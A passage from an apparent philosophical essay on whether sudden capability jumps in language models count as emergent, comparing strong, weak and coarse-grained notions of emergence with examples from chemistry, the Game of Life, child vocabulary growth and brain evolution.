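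At the end, this person could justify every step that led to the answer 1,053. They might still have no idea how the model adds, or whether it would get 557 plus 497 right. They could find out what any intervention would do by repeating the calculation, for that problem or for a network with one head disabled, but they wouldn't know each result until they had calculated it.

The explanation of modular addition as rotation is much more useful than the full calculation, though less exact. It covers every pair of numbers at once, shows why the correct answer gets the highest score, and leaves out thousands of details that don't affect that result.

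Mathematicians also distinguish between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians accepted the theorem but still felt that they didn't know why it was true.

Some derivations may have no shorter version. Symons explains that we can find where Jupiter will be on a future date with one calculation, but we may have to simulate a turbulent fluid step by step to find where a particle in it will be. If no shortcut exists, that is an objective fact, not just a sign of our ignorance. Symons concludes that the result cannot be explained in terms of the starting conditions, and counts the sequence of steps that cannot be shortened as a scientifically respectable brute fact.

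This seems to stretch the word "brute" too far. If two substances flashed blue for no reason, even an unlimited mind would find nothing to understand. The particle's position does have a reason, but it involves more steps than we can take in together. A mind that could do so would see why the particle ends up where it does, so the position would be intelligible by Strawson's standard.

No one has shown that the abilities of large models have no shorter explanation. Researchers have found some shortcuts, such as the formula for hints, which forecasts a larger model's test score but can't predict its individual answers or explain how it reaches them. Proving that no better shortcut exists for some ability would require a proof that covers every possible description of the network, including those in variables nobody has tried.

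## Three meanings of emergence and what each says of capability jumps

Researchers who call an ability emergent may mean that nobody could deduce it from the network's parts, or that the only way to derive it is to run the whole calculation. Others mean almost the opposite, that the network has become simple enough in some respect to describe briefly. A capability jump can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others, and each meaning has different consequences for what we can understand.

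### Properties that nobody could deduce from the parts

The idea that some properties can't be deduced goes back to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), he distinguishes two ways causes act together. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up exactly where it would be if the forces had acted one after the other. Anyone who knows what each force does alone can work out what they do together. Chemistry seemed different to Mill, because water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. He called laws "heteropathic" if they take effect only when causes combine and don't follow from adding up the causes' separate effects.

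Mill thought chemists could still reason about compounds despite heteropathic laws. A compound still weighs as much as its elements, and these laws can combine in regular ways. He hoped chemists would find some constant relation between the properties of compounds and those of their elements, which would let them foresee a new compound before making it.

Mill also gives an example that resembles a capability jump. Suppose a certain quantity of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. The heat increases steadily but the effect changes in kind, so it makes no sense to ask whether the effects are proportional to the heat. Scale seemed to affect GPT-3 in a similar way. But a disproportionate effect is poor evidence that a new law has begun to operate. An exact-match score also rises out of proportion to its cause, through ordinary multiplication,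 and physicists can now explain melting by the motions and attractions of molecules.

In *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad defined emergence precisely. Suppose that certain wholes consist of A, B and C in an arrangement R. A property of these wholes is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how A, B and C behave alone and in other arrangements. A clock has no emergent properties in this sense, because someone who had never seen one could predict how it would run from the arrangement of its springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics.

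Broad pointed out that knowing how the parts behave separately is never enough to predict how the whole behaves. Two taps that each fill a tank at a known rate may not fill it at the sum of those rates when both are open, since they may share a pipe. We also need a law of composition, a rule for how the separate behaviours combine, which we can learn only from experience. The law we use for clocks also works for other machines, but as far as anyone knew in 1925, chemists had no such general law for silver chloride and had to study samples of the compound itself.

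Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms directly, so that difficulty of calculation would not matter. If the properties of compounds are emergent, the archangel could predict a new compound no better than a chemist could. If they aren't, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, with three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen, and that ammonia is a gas that dissolves readily in water.

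But Broad argued that even then the archangel could not deduce what ammonia smells like. It could work out what the gas would do to the lining of the nose and the nerves, but not that these changes would come with that smell, or any smell, unless someone told it or it had smelled ammonia itself. Broad was therefore certain that the laws connecting matter with smells and colours are emergent, but he considered emergence in chemistry only a possibility. His contemporary Samuel Alexander went further about life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Alexander held that we must accept life with "natural piety" as a new quality, because it "admits no explanation".

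### How chemistry lost its best examples

Broad's book came out a year before Schrödinger's equation. In 1927 the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied that equation to two hydrogen atoms. They found that if the two electrons have opposite spins, the atoms' total energy falls as they approach each other and reaches a minimum at a certain distance. The atoms stay near that distance, chemically bonded, because separating them takes energy. If the electrons have the same spin, the atoms repel each other.

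This first calculation gave a bond about two thirds as strong as the measured one. By 1933, Hubert James and Albert Coolidge had reduced the error to about 1% with a better approximation. Both calculations used the same equation and electrical forces as for a single atom, with no special law for hydrogen molecules, so physicists had found the kind of general law of composition that Broad thought might not exist. Larger molecules need much rougher approximations.

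In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim concluded from such cases that a property is emergent only relative to a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts, and a list of attributes of those parts. The property counts as emergent if nobody can deduce it from those attributes using that theory, but it may lose this status when the theory improves.

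The list of attributes matters because without it the test is too easy to pass. If we count "forms a pungent gas with nitrogen" as an attribute of hydrogen, the pungency of ammonia follows at once. Broad had also seen this, and wrote that we can either give each element "latent" properties that appear only in certain compounds or say that we don't know the law of composition, and that the choice makes little practical difference.

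This account suits capability jumps well. GPT-3's ability to add was emergent relative to a theory that extends the scores of smaller models in a straight line, but a comparable rise in school mathematics is not emergent relative to the formula for hints. Calling a jump emergent therefore means that researchers could not deduce it at the time, much as calling it unforeseen means that they did not predict it. It does not imply a permanent limit on understanding.

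Broad's argument about ammonia is harder to answer in this way, because it would apply to any theory that described only the structure and motion of matter, not just to the chemistry of 1925.

### Strong emergence and the arithmetic of a network

The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks there is exactly one clear case, which is consciousness. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains, he argues, still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. Chalmers does not conclude that consciousness floats free of the brain. He thinks that an exact copy of a brain would have the same experiences, but only because of a further basic law connecting the two. (On the Humean view, such a law would be no more opaque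 to reason than the laws of physics.)

Chalmers also describes a possibility that is more relevant to abilities. There could be basic laws that apply only when parts form certain complex configurations, and that change how the parts behave. He finds this coherent but knows of no clear example. In a neural network, such a law would look like a hardware fault, because the arithmetic already determines what every unit does.

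Broad said that nobody can work out a law of composition from the parts alone, but the developers of a neural network already know this law because they choose how each unit combines its inputs. Usually, the unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. An archangel who knew this rule, the parameters and the connections could deduce each answer. Chalmers accordingly lists the behaviour of connectionist networks, as neural networks were once called, among the properties that are deducible, "perhaps with great difficulty".

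Deduction may not be the best test of strong emergence. The philosopher Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, also distinguishes weak from strong emergence, but by whether each is compatible with physicalism. According to *Emergence's Collapse Problem*, she argues that failure of deduction is not unique to strong emergence. If she is right, even a proof that nobody could deduce an ability wouldn't show that the ability was strongly emergent, and nobody has such a proof for capability jumps.

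### Properties that take a simulation to derive

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and finds no thriving research that uses it. He proposes a more modest notion, weak emergence, for the sciences of complexity. In a system S made of many small parts, a rule D determines how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property P of S is weakly emergent if one can derive P from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation. If S is closed and D is deterministic, the only external condition is the starting state, and simulating S means applying D to that state, then to the result, and so on.

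Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive and otherwise dies.

Three living cells in a horizontal row show how the rule works. The two end cells have one living neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two, so it survives. The cells directly above and below it have three each, so they come alive, and the row is now vertical. The next step turns it back, so we know without simulating it that the row will be vertical after 1,000,001 steps. A five-cell pattern called the glider is almost as easy to predict, because it returns to its original shape every four steps, having moved one cell diagonally. After 4,000 steps it will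 have moved 1,000 cells.

The R pentomino also starts with five living cells but has no such pattern. Over the first four steps, the number of living cells goes from 5 to 6, 7, 9 and then 8. The debris includes five stable squares after 100 steps but only three after 150. Bedau asked whether the R pentomino grows for ever, and wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to let it run. It doesn't, because the number of living cells stays at 116 from step 1,103 onwards, with some of them in six gliders travelling outwards.

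Those six gliders contain 30 of the 116 cells, and the other 86 belong to small patterns that stay in place. The R pentomino's fate seems to be weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, while the future position of a lone glider is not. Chalmers treats gliders as a clear case of weak emergence because he uses the term for whatever is unexpected given the rules, so in his sense a jump is weakly emergent for anyone it surprises. Bedau wants weak emergence to be a fact that doesn't depend on the observer. He says that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate the system, though it would do so faster than we can.

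Critics doubt that Bedau has found such a fact. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that Epstein describes his view as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the large scale and the small, and that Wilson thinks it concerns only what we can know. Bedau answers that a short derivation either exists or doesn't, whether or not anyone has looked for it.

This seems right for a whole class of cases but less clear for a single one. A program that prints "116" gives the correct final cell count for the R pentomino without simulating anything. The program is obviously a cheat, since its author had to run the simulation first, but the definition should include a reason why it doesn't count as a derivation. The claim that no quick method works for every starting pattern is clearer. Conway proved that patterns in Life can carry out any computation, and no general procedure can determine whether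 an arbitrary computation will ever stop. This limits shortcuts in general, but it doesn't settle whether a particular pattern has one.

### Whether training runs need simulating

In a training run, the small parts are the parameters, D is the rule that adjusts them, and the external conditions are the seed and the training data. Training the model is the simulation, so anyone with enough computers can derive the model's abilities by training it. Those abilities are weakly emergent if there is no quicker way to derive them.

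Some jumps can be predicted without simulating every step. The small network described earlier has an output of 2 × 0.8ⁿ after n steps and succeeds once this falls below 0.5. That happens when n exceeds ln 4 / ln 1.25, or about 6.2, so the jump comes at the seventh step. The calculation would be just as quick if the jump came at the millionth step, so the jump is sudden but not weakly emergent. Nor is grokking weakly emergent in the very simple models where researchers can derive when it will happen.

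Nobody has a comparable derivation for a large language model. Researchers can forecast the results of a large training run from small runs that can cost less than 1% as much, but these forecasts rely on constants fitted to other runs, not on a derivation from the rule that adjusts the parameters. Similar forecasts are possible in Life. Most random starting patterns settle down with roughly 3% of the cells alive, which we know only because people have simulated many of them.

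Successful forecasts give us a reason to look for a derivation of large models' abilities, much as the regularity of eclipses gave astronomers something for a theory of gravity to explain. But the forecasts don't show that these abilities fail Bedau's test.

Different features of the same run may also need to be classified differently. Loss follows a fitted law, and average scores usually depend little on the seed. Whether a small model with a particular seed will learn to copy is a better candidate for weak emergence, since at present the only way to find out is to train it. Even then, there may be a way to predict the result without training. In modular addition, the choice of frequencies looked arbitrary until researchers traced it to features of the random starting values.

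Bedau allows looser versions of his definition, including one that covers properties we could derive without simulation, but only in more steps than any human could grasp. The abilities of large models may well meet that standard. However, this version makes emergence depend partly on what people can grasp, which he had wanted to avoid.

If an ability is weakly emergent, nobody can derive it beforehand with much less work than training takes. This limits forecasting more than explanation. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau argues that weakly emergent phenomena are reducible to the small-scale facts and consist in nothing more. He also warned in 1997 that a simulation can obscure simpler large-scale explanations that hold across many systems. Researchers might have to train a network to find out what it will learn, but then be able to explain the result in a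 few lines, as they did with addition by rotation.

### Properties that allow a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues hold that emergence requires, at a minimum, a coarse-grained description, one that uses fewer variables than a full account of the parts and still predicts what the system does. A glass of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but an engineer can predict how the water will flow using bulk quantities such as density and pressure. Once the engineer knows those quantities, details about individual molecules hardly improve the prediction.

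Nothing in this requires a sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

- **Scaling.** Adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a brief description.
- **Criticality.** The system reorganises rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
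- **Compression.** The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work better.
- **Novel bases.** The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up many patterns.
- **Generalization.** What the system learned on one task helps it with different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In systems with "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts with simple interactions produce complex behaviour. A quartz crystal, for example, generates a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, economies and language models, absorb a lot of structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually, so a complex ability is less surprising than it would be in a crystal.

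Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. In a flock, for example, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. Showing this kind of emergence requires identifying both the local mechanism and the large-scale property, and test scores show only the large-scale property. A language model that stored a separate counterpart for every feature of the world in its training text could be extremely capable without containing any coarse-grained model of that world.

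A jump in capability is therefore not evidence of emergence by itself. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last component is in place. Its performance then rises abruptly, but that doesn't make it emergent. The same is true of a network that fails at a task until it acquires the last of ten sub-skills. They also doubt the comparison between capability jumps and water freezing or boiling, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" stands for billions of parameters and a huge body of interdependent text.

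Krakauer and colleagues discuss one candidate for emergence that involved no increase in scale. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and because it was unclear whether the network relied on it to choose moves.

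The modular addition network seems a stronger case. Five frequencies account for nearly all of its behaviour, which satisfies the conditions about compression and novel bases. It also began to succeed on new problems suddenly. It meets the generalization condition less well, because it learned to add new pairs of numbers but not to do a different kind of task.

This example also exposes a tension in the account. Krakauer and colleagues say that we would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training "programmed" it, yet researchers trained this network to do exactly what it does. If such training rules out emergence, the network's behaviour isn't emergent, even though it has a short description. But if a short description is enough, a pocket calculator has emergent abilities too. Krakauer and colleagues accept that all engineered systems have something like emergent abilities, and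 say that people rarely use the word for these systems because someone designed them.

In notes from 1990, included in his 2002 paper, Chalmers suggested counting a property as emergent if the designers were not aiming at it. He mentions an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, a number nobody chose. By this test, GPT-3's addition is emergent, because OpenAI trained the model to predict text. The small network's addition is not emergent, but its use of rotation is. The distinction is reasonable, but it concerns the designers' intentions rather than how intelligible the network is.

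On Krakauer and colleagues' account, an emergent ability is easier to understand because it has a shorter description. Without one, nothing much simpler than the full calculation would predict how the network behaves.

### Havlík's argument from single neurons

Havlík agrees that a jump on a chart can't define emergence. If developers had only ever trained very large models, every ability would be present from the start, and there would be no small models for comparison. The abilities would still arise from the same internal processes, so Havlík concludes that emergence must depend on those processes. This argument is a good objection to any definition based on model size.

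Havlík argues that networks have emergent abilities because nobody can infer what the whole network does from what single neurons do. Part of the support is that training, like the weather, follows fixed rules but magnifies tiny differences in its starting point. Havlík cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen (2021) that changing one initial weight (the parameter on a connection) by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as replacing all the weights with new random values.

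This sensitivity is a good reason to expect that nobody can predict the final parameters in detail, but a much weaker reason to expect that nobody can predict abilities. If a tiny change amounts to choosing a new seed, it usually produces a model with similar scores, because new seeds usually do. The exceptions are abilities that appear with some seeds and not others. For other abilities, sensitivity affects the network's parameters more than what the network can do. That is encouraging for a coarse-grained description, which has to leave out details that don't affect the behaviour it predicts.

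Havlík also claims that the two levels are "symmetrically irreducible", meaning that one cannot analytically derive the model's abilities from the behaviour of each neuron, or vice versa.

The second half of this claim is true, but it doesn't prevent the parts from determining the whole. If the average of two numbers is 5, we can't tell whether they are 4 and 6 or 1 and 9, even though the numbers fully determine the average. Similarly, many different networks can have the same ability, just as many arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature.

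The first half depends on what we are allowed to know about the neurons. If we know only how each one behaves by itself, we can't infer the network's abilities. Havlík's premise is then true but trivial, because by Broad's argument we couldn't infer how a clock runs from such knowledge of its parts either. The premise would make networks special if it still held when we also knew how the neurons are connected, but it is false in that case because we could then calculate every answer the network will give.

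Havlík's wording also shifts. Early in the paper, Havlík says that it is "practically impossible" to predict when an ability will appear. Later, when discussing grokking, Havlík says that there is no satisfactory way, "in principle and even more so in practice", to deduce a network's generalisation from a detailed description of its neurons. The argument in between is about complexity, nonlinearity and sensitivity, which make a deduction long or fragile but not impossible. In the best-studied case of grokking, Nanda and colleagues used the network's parameters and activity to show how it gets new sums right.

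Havlík cites Bedau for support, but Bedau's definition conflicts with Havlík's view. Bedau defines a weakly emergent property as one that we can derive, though only by running a simulation. Havlík suggests speaking of "realisation" instead for networks, because their abilities come about only through actual training. But that training is still a calculation that produces the abilities from the starting values and the data.

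Havlík points out that philosophers dispute whether anyone has fully derived the laws of heat from the motions of molecules, and suggests that the same may hold for any large system and its parts. If so, a network's abilities would be about as irreducible as the temperature of a gas, which physicists understand very well.

### Whether the word explains anything

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people offer "emergence" as an explanation when it explains nothing. He argued that the usual definition, taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark, and that calling intelligence emergent, like calling it magical, gives us no new predictions about it. He accepted the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows, as when chemistry is said to emerge from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

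DragonGod, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, answered in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* that calling something emergent classifies it but isn't meant to explain it. Knowing that a sorting algorithm is recursive, meaning that it applies itself to smaller versions of the problem, isn't enough to write it, but does rule out many other algorithms. Similarly, calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain implies that single neurons have none of it, which could turn out to be false.

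DragonGod counts any property as emergent if the whole has it and the parts don't. Bedau calls this broad notion nominal emergence. As a commenter, gjm, objected, a brain's property of weighing more than a kilogram then qualifies. Nearly every ability of a neural network qualifies too, since no single unit can add three-digit numbers or translate French. The reply is right that a classification can be useful without being an explanation, but this one doesn't distinguish abilities that arrive in jumps from those that improve steadily.

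Some people do speak of emergence in the way Yudkowsky criticized. *Is Emergence Magic?*, a later post on the same forum, reports that a search for the phrase "the power of emergence" soon turned up an interview containing the words "Emergence is something magical". In AI the risk is subtler. When Wei and colleagues called three-digit addition emergent, they were classifying it by how it appeared on a chart, and they said openly that they had few explanations. A reader who knows the philosophical meaning could easily take the word to mean that no explanation exists.

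The narrower meanings avoid the charge of emptiness because each rules something out. Strong emergence rules out deducing the behavior from the parts, and weak emergence rules out a shortcut for deducing it. Krakauer and colleagues' account comes closest to what Yudkowsky asked for, because anyone who claims emergence in their sense must produce the shorter description and show that it predicts what the network does.

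| Meaning | What it requires | Whether capability jumps meet it | Limit on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong emergence (Broad, Chalmers) | Nobody could deduce the property, even from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement | No, for abilities as tests measure them, because the network's arithmetic determines every answer | If a property met it, no reasoner could see from the parts alone why the whole has it |
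| Weak emergence (Bedau) | One can derive the property, but only by simulating the system | Unproven for large models; false for some very simple ones, where a formula gives the time of the jump | Nobody could derive the ability beforehand with much less work than training, but a short explanation afterwards remains possible |
| Coarse-grained description (Krakauer and colleagues) | A description in fewer variables still predicts what the system does | Only where researchers find such a description, as for modular addition; the jump itself is no evidence | None; understanding suffers when an ability has no such description |

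## Where comparisons with minds fail

Capability jumps need not share whatever is mysterious about minds, even though people also use the word "emergence" for the way minds arise from brains. Comparisons with brains, children and evolution can be useful, but each fails in some respect.

### Consciousness and the explanatory gap

A living brain can be conscious although no single brain cell is, and a neural network can add three-digit numbers although no single unit can. The comparison is right to the extent that, in both cases, the whole has something its parts lack.

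The puzzle about consciousness, however, is about experience, not what a brain can do. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, called it the explanatory gap and illustrated it by comparing heat with pain. People identified heat by its effects, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand, before they knew it was the motion of molecules. Once physics shows how moving molecules produce these effects, only how warmth feels remains to be explained.

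Pain also has a causal role, since it warns us of damage and makes us avoid it. The firing of certain nerve fibres might fully explain that role. But our concept of pain includes how it feels, and nothing about the fibres seems to suit that feeling better than any other. Levine concludes only that the physical account leaves the feeling unexplained, not that pain is non-physical.

An ability is like heat in this respect, because we identify it by what a system does. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) argues that to explain a cognitive function, we need only specify a mechanism that performs it. For example, biologists explained genes by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who accepted this but still asked how DNA could be a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene". The same goes for someone who accepts that a small network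 gets its sums right by rotation but still asks how it can add.

Chalmers calls the problems of explaining abilities "easy", though he expects those about the human mind to take a century or two to solve. An ability can therefore be very hard to explain without being mysterious in the way that experience is.

*When philosophical nuance matters* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block in which the population of China simulates a brain, with each person acting as a neuron and communicating with the others by telephone. Many people doubt that this system would feel anything. But if it reliably gave the right answers to sums, there would be no comparable doubt that it could add.

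A high score is only fallible evidence of competence, as Millière and Buckner stress, because a model may have seen the questions before or be relying on superficial patterns. An explanation of competence therefore has to cover what the model does when the questions change, but this is still a question about behavior. "Understanding" is more ambiguous, since some people think it has to involve experience. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues that it doesn't, and that language models are sensitive to the structure of meaning without being aware of it. If the paper is wrong, the explanatory gap may apply to understanding, but it won't apply to test scores.

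Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, reply that minds are no different from abilities here. Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, imagines a vitalist who grants that biologists can explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but insists that they haven't explained life itself. We would say the vitalist is mistaken, because there is nothing more to being alive than doing such things. Dennett thinks people make the same mistake when they ask for an explanation of experience beyond an explanation of everything consciousness does.

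Chalmers thinks the cases differ because vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could perform the functions of life, whereas the question about experience remains even if we grant that the brain performs all its functions. Dennett answers that the functions are exactly what people wonder about. He thinks that if we set aside an experience's power to delight, distract or remind us, all that remains is a conviction that there must be something more. The dispute is hard to settle because each side relies heavily on what it finds conceivable. But neither side gives us a reason to think abilities are inexplicable. On Chalmers's view, abilities lack the feature that makes experience hard to explain, and Dennett denies that even experience has that feature.

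The dispute about whether AI could be conscious doesn't change this either, because the same arithmetic produces the network's answers whoever is right. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* suggests that consciousness may be limited to living systems, so a conscious machine might have to resemble an organism more closely than a digital computer does. *AI and Consciousness* argues that experts don't know whether AI could be conscious, and that consciousness in near-term AI may be impossible but isn't obviously so.

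### Children's vocabulary spurts

In their second year, children begin to learn words much faster. This spurt looks like a sign of a change in the child's mind. Psychologists have proposed several candidates for that change, including a "naming insight", the discovery that things have names.

McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, showed that the spurt in children's vocabulary does not require a change in how they learn. It occurs if children learn many words in parallel, and few words are easy while many more are harder.

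McMurray simulated this with 10,000 words. At every time step, each word gained one point, and the simulated child learned a word when its points reached that word's threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve with its peak at 4,000 steps. The number of words learned between times t₁ and t₂ is then the area under the curve between those times,

words learned = ∫ f(t) dt, from t₁ to t₂,

where f(t) is the number of words per time step with a threshold of t. Learning speeds up for as long as f is rising. If the standard deviation of the thresholds is 1,000 steps, for illustration, the totals are:

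| Time steps | Words known | Words learned in the last 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 228 | 214 |
| 3,000 | 1,587 | 1,359 |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 3,413 |
| 5,000 | 8,413 | 3,413 |
| 6,000 | 9,772 | 1,359 |

The simulated child learns about a hundred times as many words in the third thousand steps as in the first, although every word gains points at the same constant rate. Learning also sped up when McMurray had each learned word make the rest harder to learn, so early words don't have to help with later ones for a spurt to occur. There was also a spurt in a version that based difficulty on how often 2,000 common English words occur in speech.

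Children may still have a naming insight, but the spurt is poor evidence for one, because we should expect a spurt either way. McMurray suggests that any system that learns many things in parallel should behave similarly, and here the comparison with AI is helpful. If a broad exam has a few easy questions and many of moderate difficulty, a steadily improving model's score will rise slowly and then quickly, even if nothing special happens inside the model.

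The comparison doesn't extend to a jump in a single skill. The simulation explains why vocabulary growth accelerates, but it assumes each word's switch from unknown to known. The quantization model also adds up many separate acquisitions without explaining each one. To explain why GPT-3 became good at three-digit addition in particular, we need something else, such as how the task was scored or the acquisition of a missing sub-skill.

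### One child and a series of models

A chart of scores against model size is like a row of different people, arranged by height, who have each taken the same test once. People often describe a series of models as if it were one growing child who learned to add somewhere between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. But OpenAI trained the networks of those two sizes separately, and the smaller one never learned to add well.

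If a child suddenly starts to add, we can ask what happened to her that week. Models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters are separate networks, so if only the larger one can add, the question is why training produced different results at the two sizes. Part of the answer may be chance variation between random seeds. For the same reason, a larger model that lacks a smaller model's skill has not forgotten it, as a child who lost the skill would have.

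A single training run is a better match for a child's development than a comparison across model sizes, because it follows one system over time. Grokking and the sudden learning of attention patterns both happen within a single run. Learning within each run can be abrupt or gradual whether performance across model sizes rises smoothly or jumps, so evidence about one can't replace evidence about the other.

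Even a single training run gives a model different input from what a child receives. Millière and Buckner note that language models learn from text and code instead of speech, and from far more words than any child hears. Image models also need large training sets, often with as many as a thousand pictures per category, whereas people can learn a new category from a few examples.

Researchers are trying to narrow this difference. *Epistemic Opacity* (Schoeman, 2024) describes a New York University project in which a small model learned to match some words with the objects they refer to, using recordings from a camera worn by one child. Such experiments can show that a certain kind of input is enough for a network to learn something, but not that children learn it the same way.

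### Larger brains in human evolution

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and humans do algebra while chimpanzees don't. This looks like a natural capability jump, in which a somewhat bigger primate brain has abilities that nobody would have expected from the smaller one.

The comparison is useful because it shows that a process can produce abilities it wasn't selecting for. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it also produced people who can prove theorems. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a language model can only predict tokens because its training rewarded it for predicting them, a mistake they call the redescription fallacy.

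The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence about scale. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours, and Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, so size alone doesn't determine what a species can do. Chimpanzees and humans also provide only two data points on how ability changes with brain size. We have fossil skulls from many of the species in between, but no measurements of their abilities.

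It is not clear exactly what a chimpanzee lacks. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, asks the reader to imagine putting a plastic wastebasket over their head and climbing a rope. A captive chimpanzee knows both objects well, but may or may not be able to combine them in its imagination. Dennett points out that animal experiments often require severe restrictions and hundreds of repetitions, which make it hard to see the full range of the animals' abilities.

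Selection also makes cause and effect harder to separate. Developers choose a network's size first and then find out what it can do. In evolution, larger brains presumably spread partly because of what they enabled their owners to do, so abilities helped to cause the growth in size as well as resulting from it. A brain also has to use some of its capacity to run a body. Schoeman, citing work by Hasson and colleagues, notes that a network doesn't need to use any for keeping balance or bringing food to the mouth.

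Humans and chimpanzees differ in their data as well as their brains, because human children grow up surrounded by language and chimpanzees in the wild don't. Much of what separates us from other apes is also cultural. People had brains of about the present size for well over 100,000 years before anyone wrote numbers in a place-value system like ours, some 4,000 years ago, so written arithmetic appeared without any jump in brain size. Krakauer and colleagues describe cultural evolution as passing on increasingly compact and effective symbols and procedures for reasoning.

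A language model of any size receives the results of that history in its training text. The 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 both learned from text that included written sums. In this respect, a series of models is better evidence about scale than human evolution, because developers can change a model's size and keep the text the same.

### Opacity in brains and networks

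Neuroscientists can't fully explain how a brain recognises a face, and AI researchers can't fully explain how a large model writes a paragraph. The philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term "epistemic opacity" to describe such processes. As the blog Crooked Timber paraphrases it, a process is opaque to someone who can't follow its steps from a known input to a known output in the time available. Opacity in this sense depends on who is examining the process and how long they have. A network may be opaque to a loan officer with an hour even if it would not be to a laboratory with a year.

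Minds are often opaque in this sense, even to their owners. Dennett asks whether you have ever eaten a live frog. Most people immediately answer no, but they can't observe how they found the answer. They can only guess that they would have remembered.

Schoeman argues that we should expect neural networks to be opaque because they resemble brains. Researchers originally built these networks as models of the brain, and both still process information by spreading it over many connected units. Schoeman claims only that networks share this kind of processing with brains, not that they model the whole mind.

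According to the argument, three steps make a network hard to follow. The network breaks a piece of information into fragments and distributes them among its units. Each unit combines fragments from different sources, then passes on a single number from which nobody could recover its inputs.

A large amount of calculation doesn't by itself make a system opaque in the way that a neural network is. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine up to 330 million positions a second. But it followed explicit rules, so its programmers could in principle trace why it chose a move.

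Schoeman then goes too far in concluding that the opacity of networks is a case of strong emergence. The thesis has two criteria for emergence, that scientists have difficulty explaining a property and that the property isn't a simple sum of the properties of the parts. A clock's ability to keep time meets the second criterion, and met the first for anyone who didn't yet understand clocks, but it isn't strongly emergent. A network's answers aren't either, because they follow from its arithmetic.

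The third step also hides less than it seems to, because although a unit's output doesn't reveal its inputs, a researcher can record those inputs before the unit combines them. Brains and networks differ most in this kind of access. Nobody can record every connection in a living human brain, whereas a network's developers have all its parameters on file. They can copy the network, rerun it on the same input, and change any single weight to see what difference it makes.

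The slow progress of neuroscience is a poor guide to how much researchers will be able to explain about networks, because experiments on networks can be better controlled. A person asked to add 556 and 497 twice may remember the answer the second time, so the two attempts can't be cleanly compared. To test whether part of a network is needed for the same sum, we can run two identical copies, with that part disabled in only one. Researchers relied on this kind of control when they moved attention patterns between saved copies of a model.

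Access isn't the same as understanding. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning doesn't come from the limitations of the people studying it, in which case more skilled researchers wouldn't remove it. Humphreys's stronger notion, essential opacity, applies when someone's nature makes it impossible for them to know the relevant steps of a process. If every multiplication is relevant, GPT-3 seems to be essentially opaque to humans, since checking the arithmetic for one token by hand would take thousands of years. But if a short description captures what matters, as it does for modular addition, most of those steps are not relevant. Whether a large model is essentially opaque depends on whether such a description exists, and we can't learn that by comparing the model with a brain.

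### Capability, intelligence and mathematics

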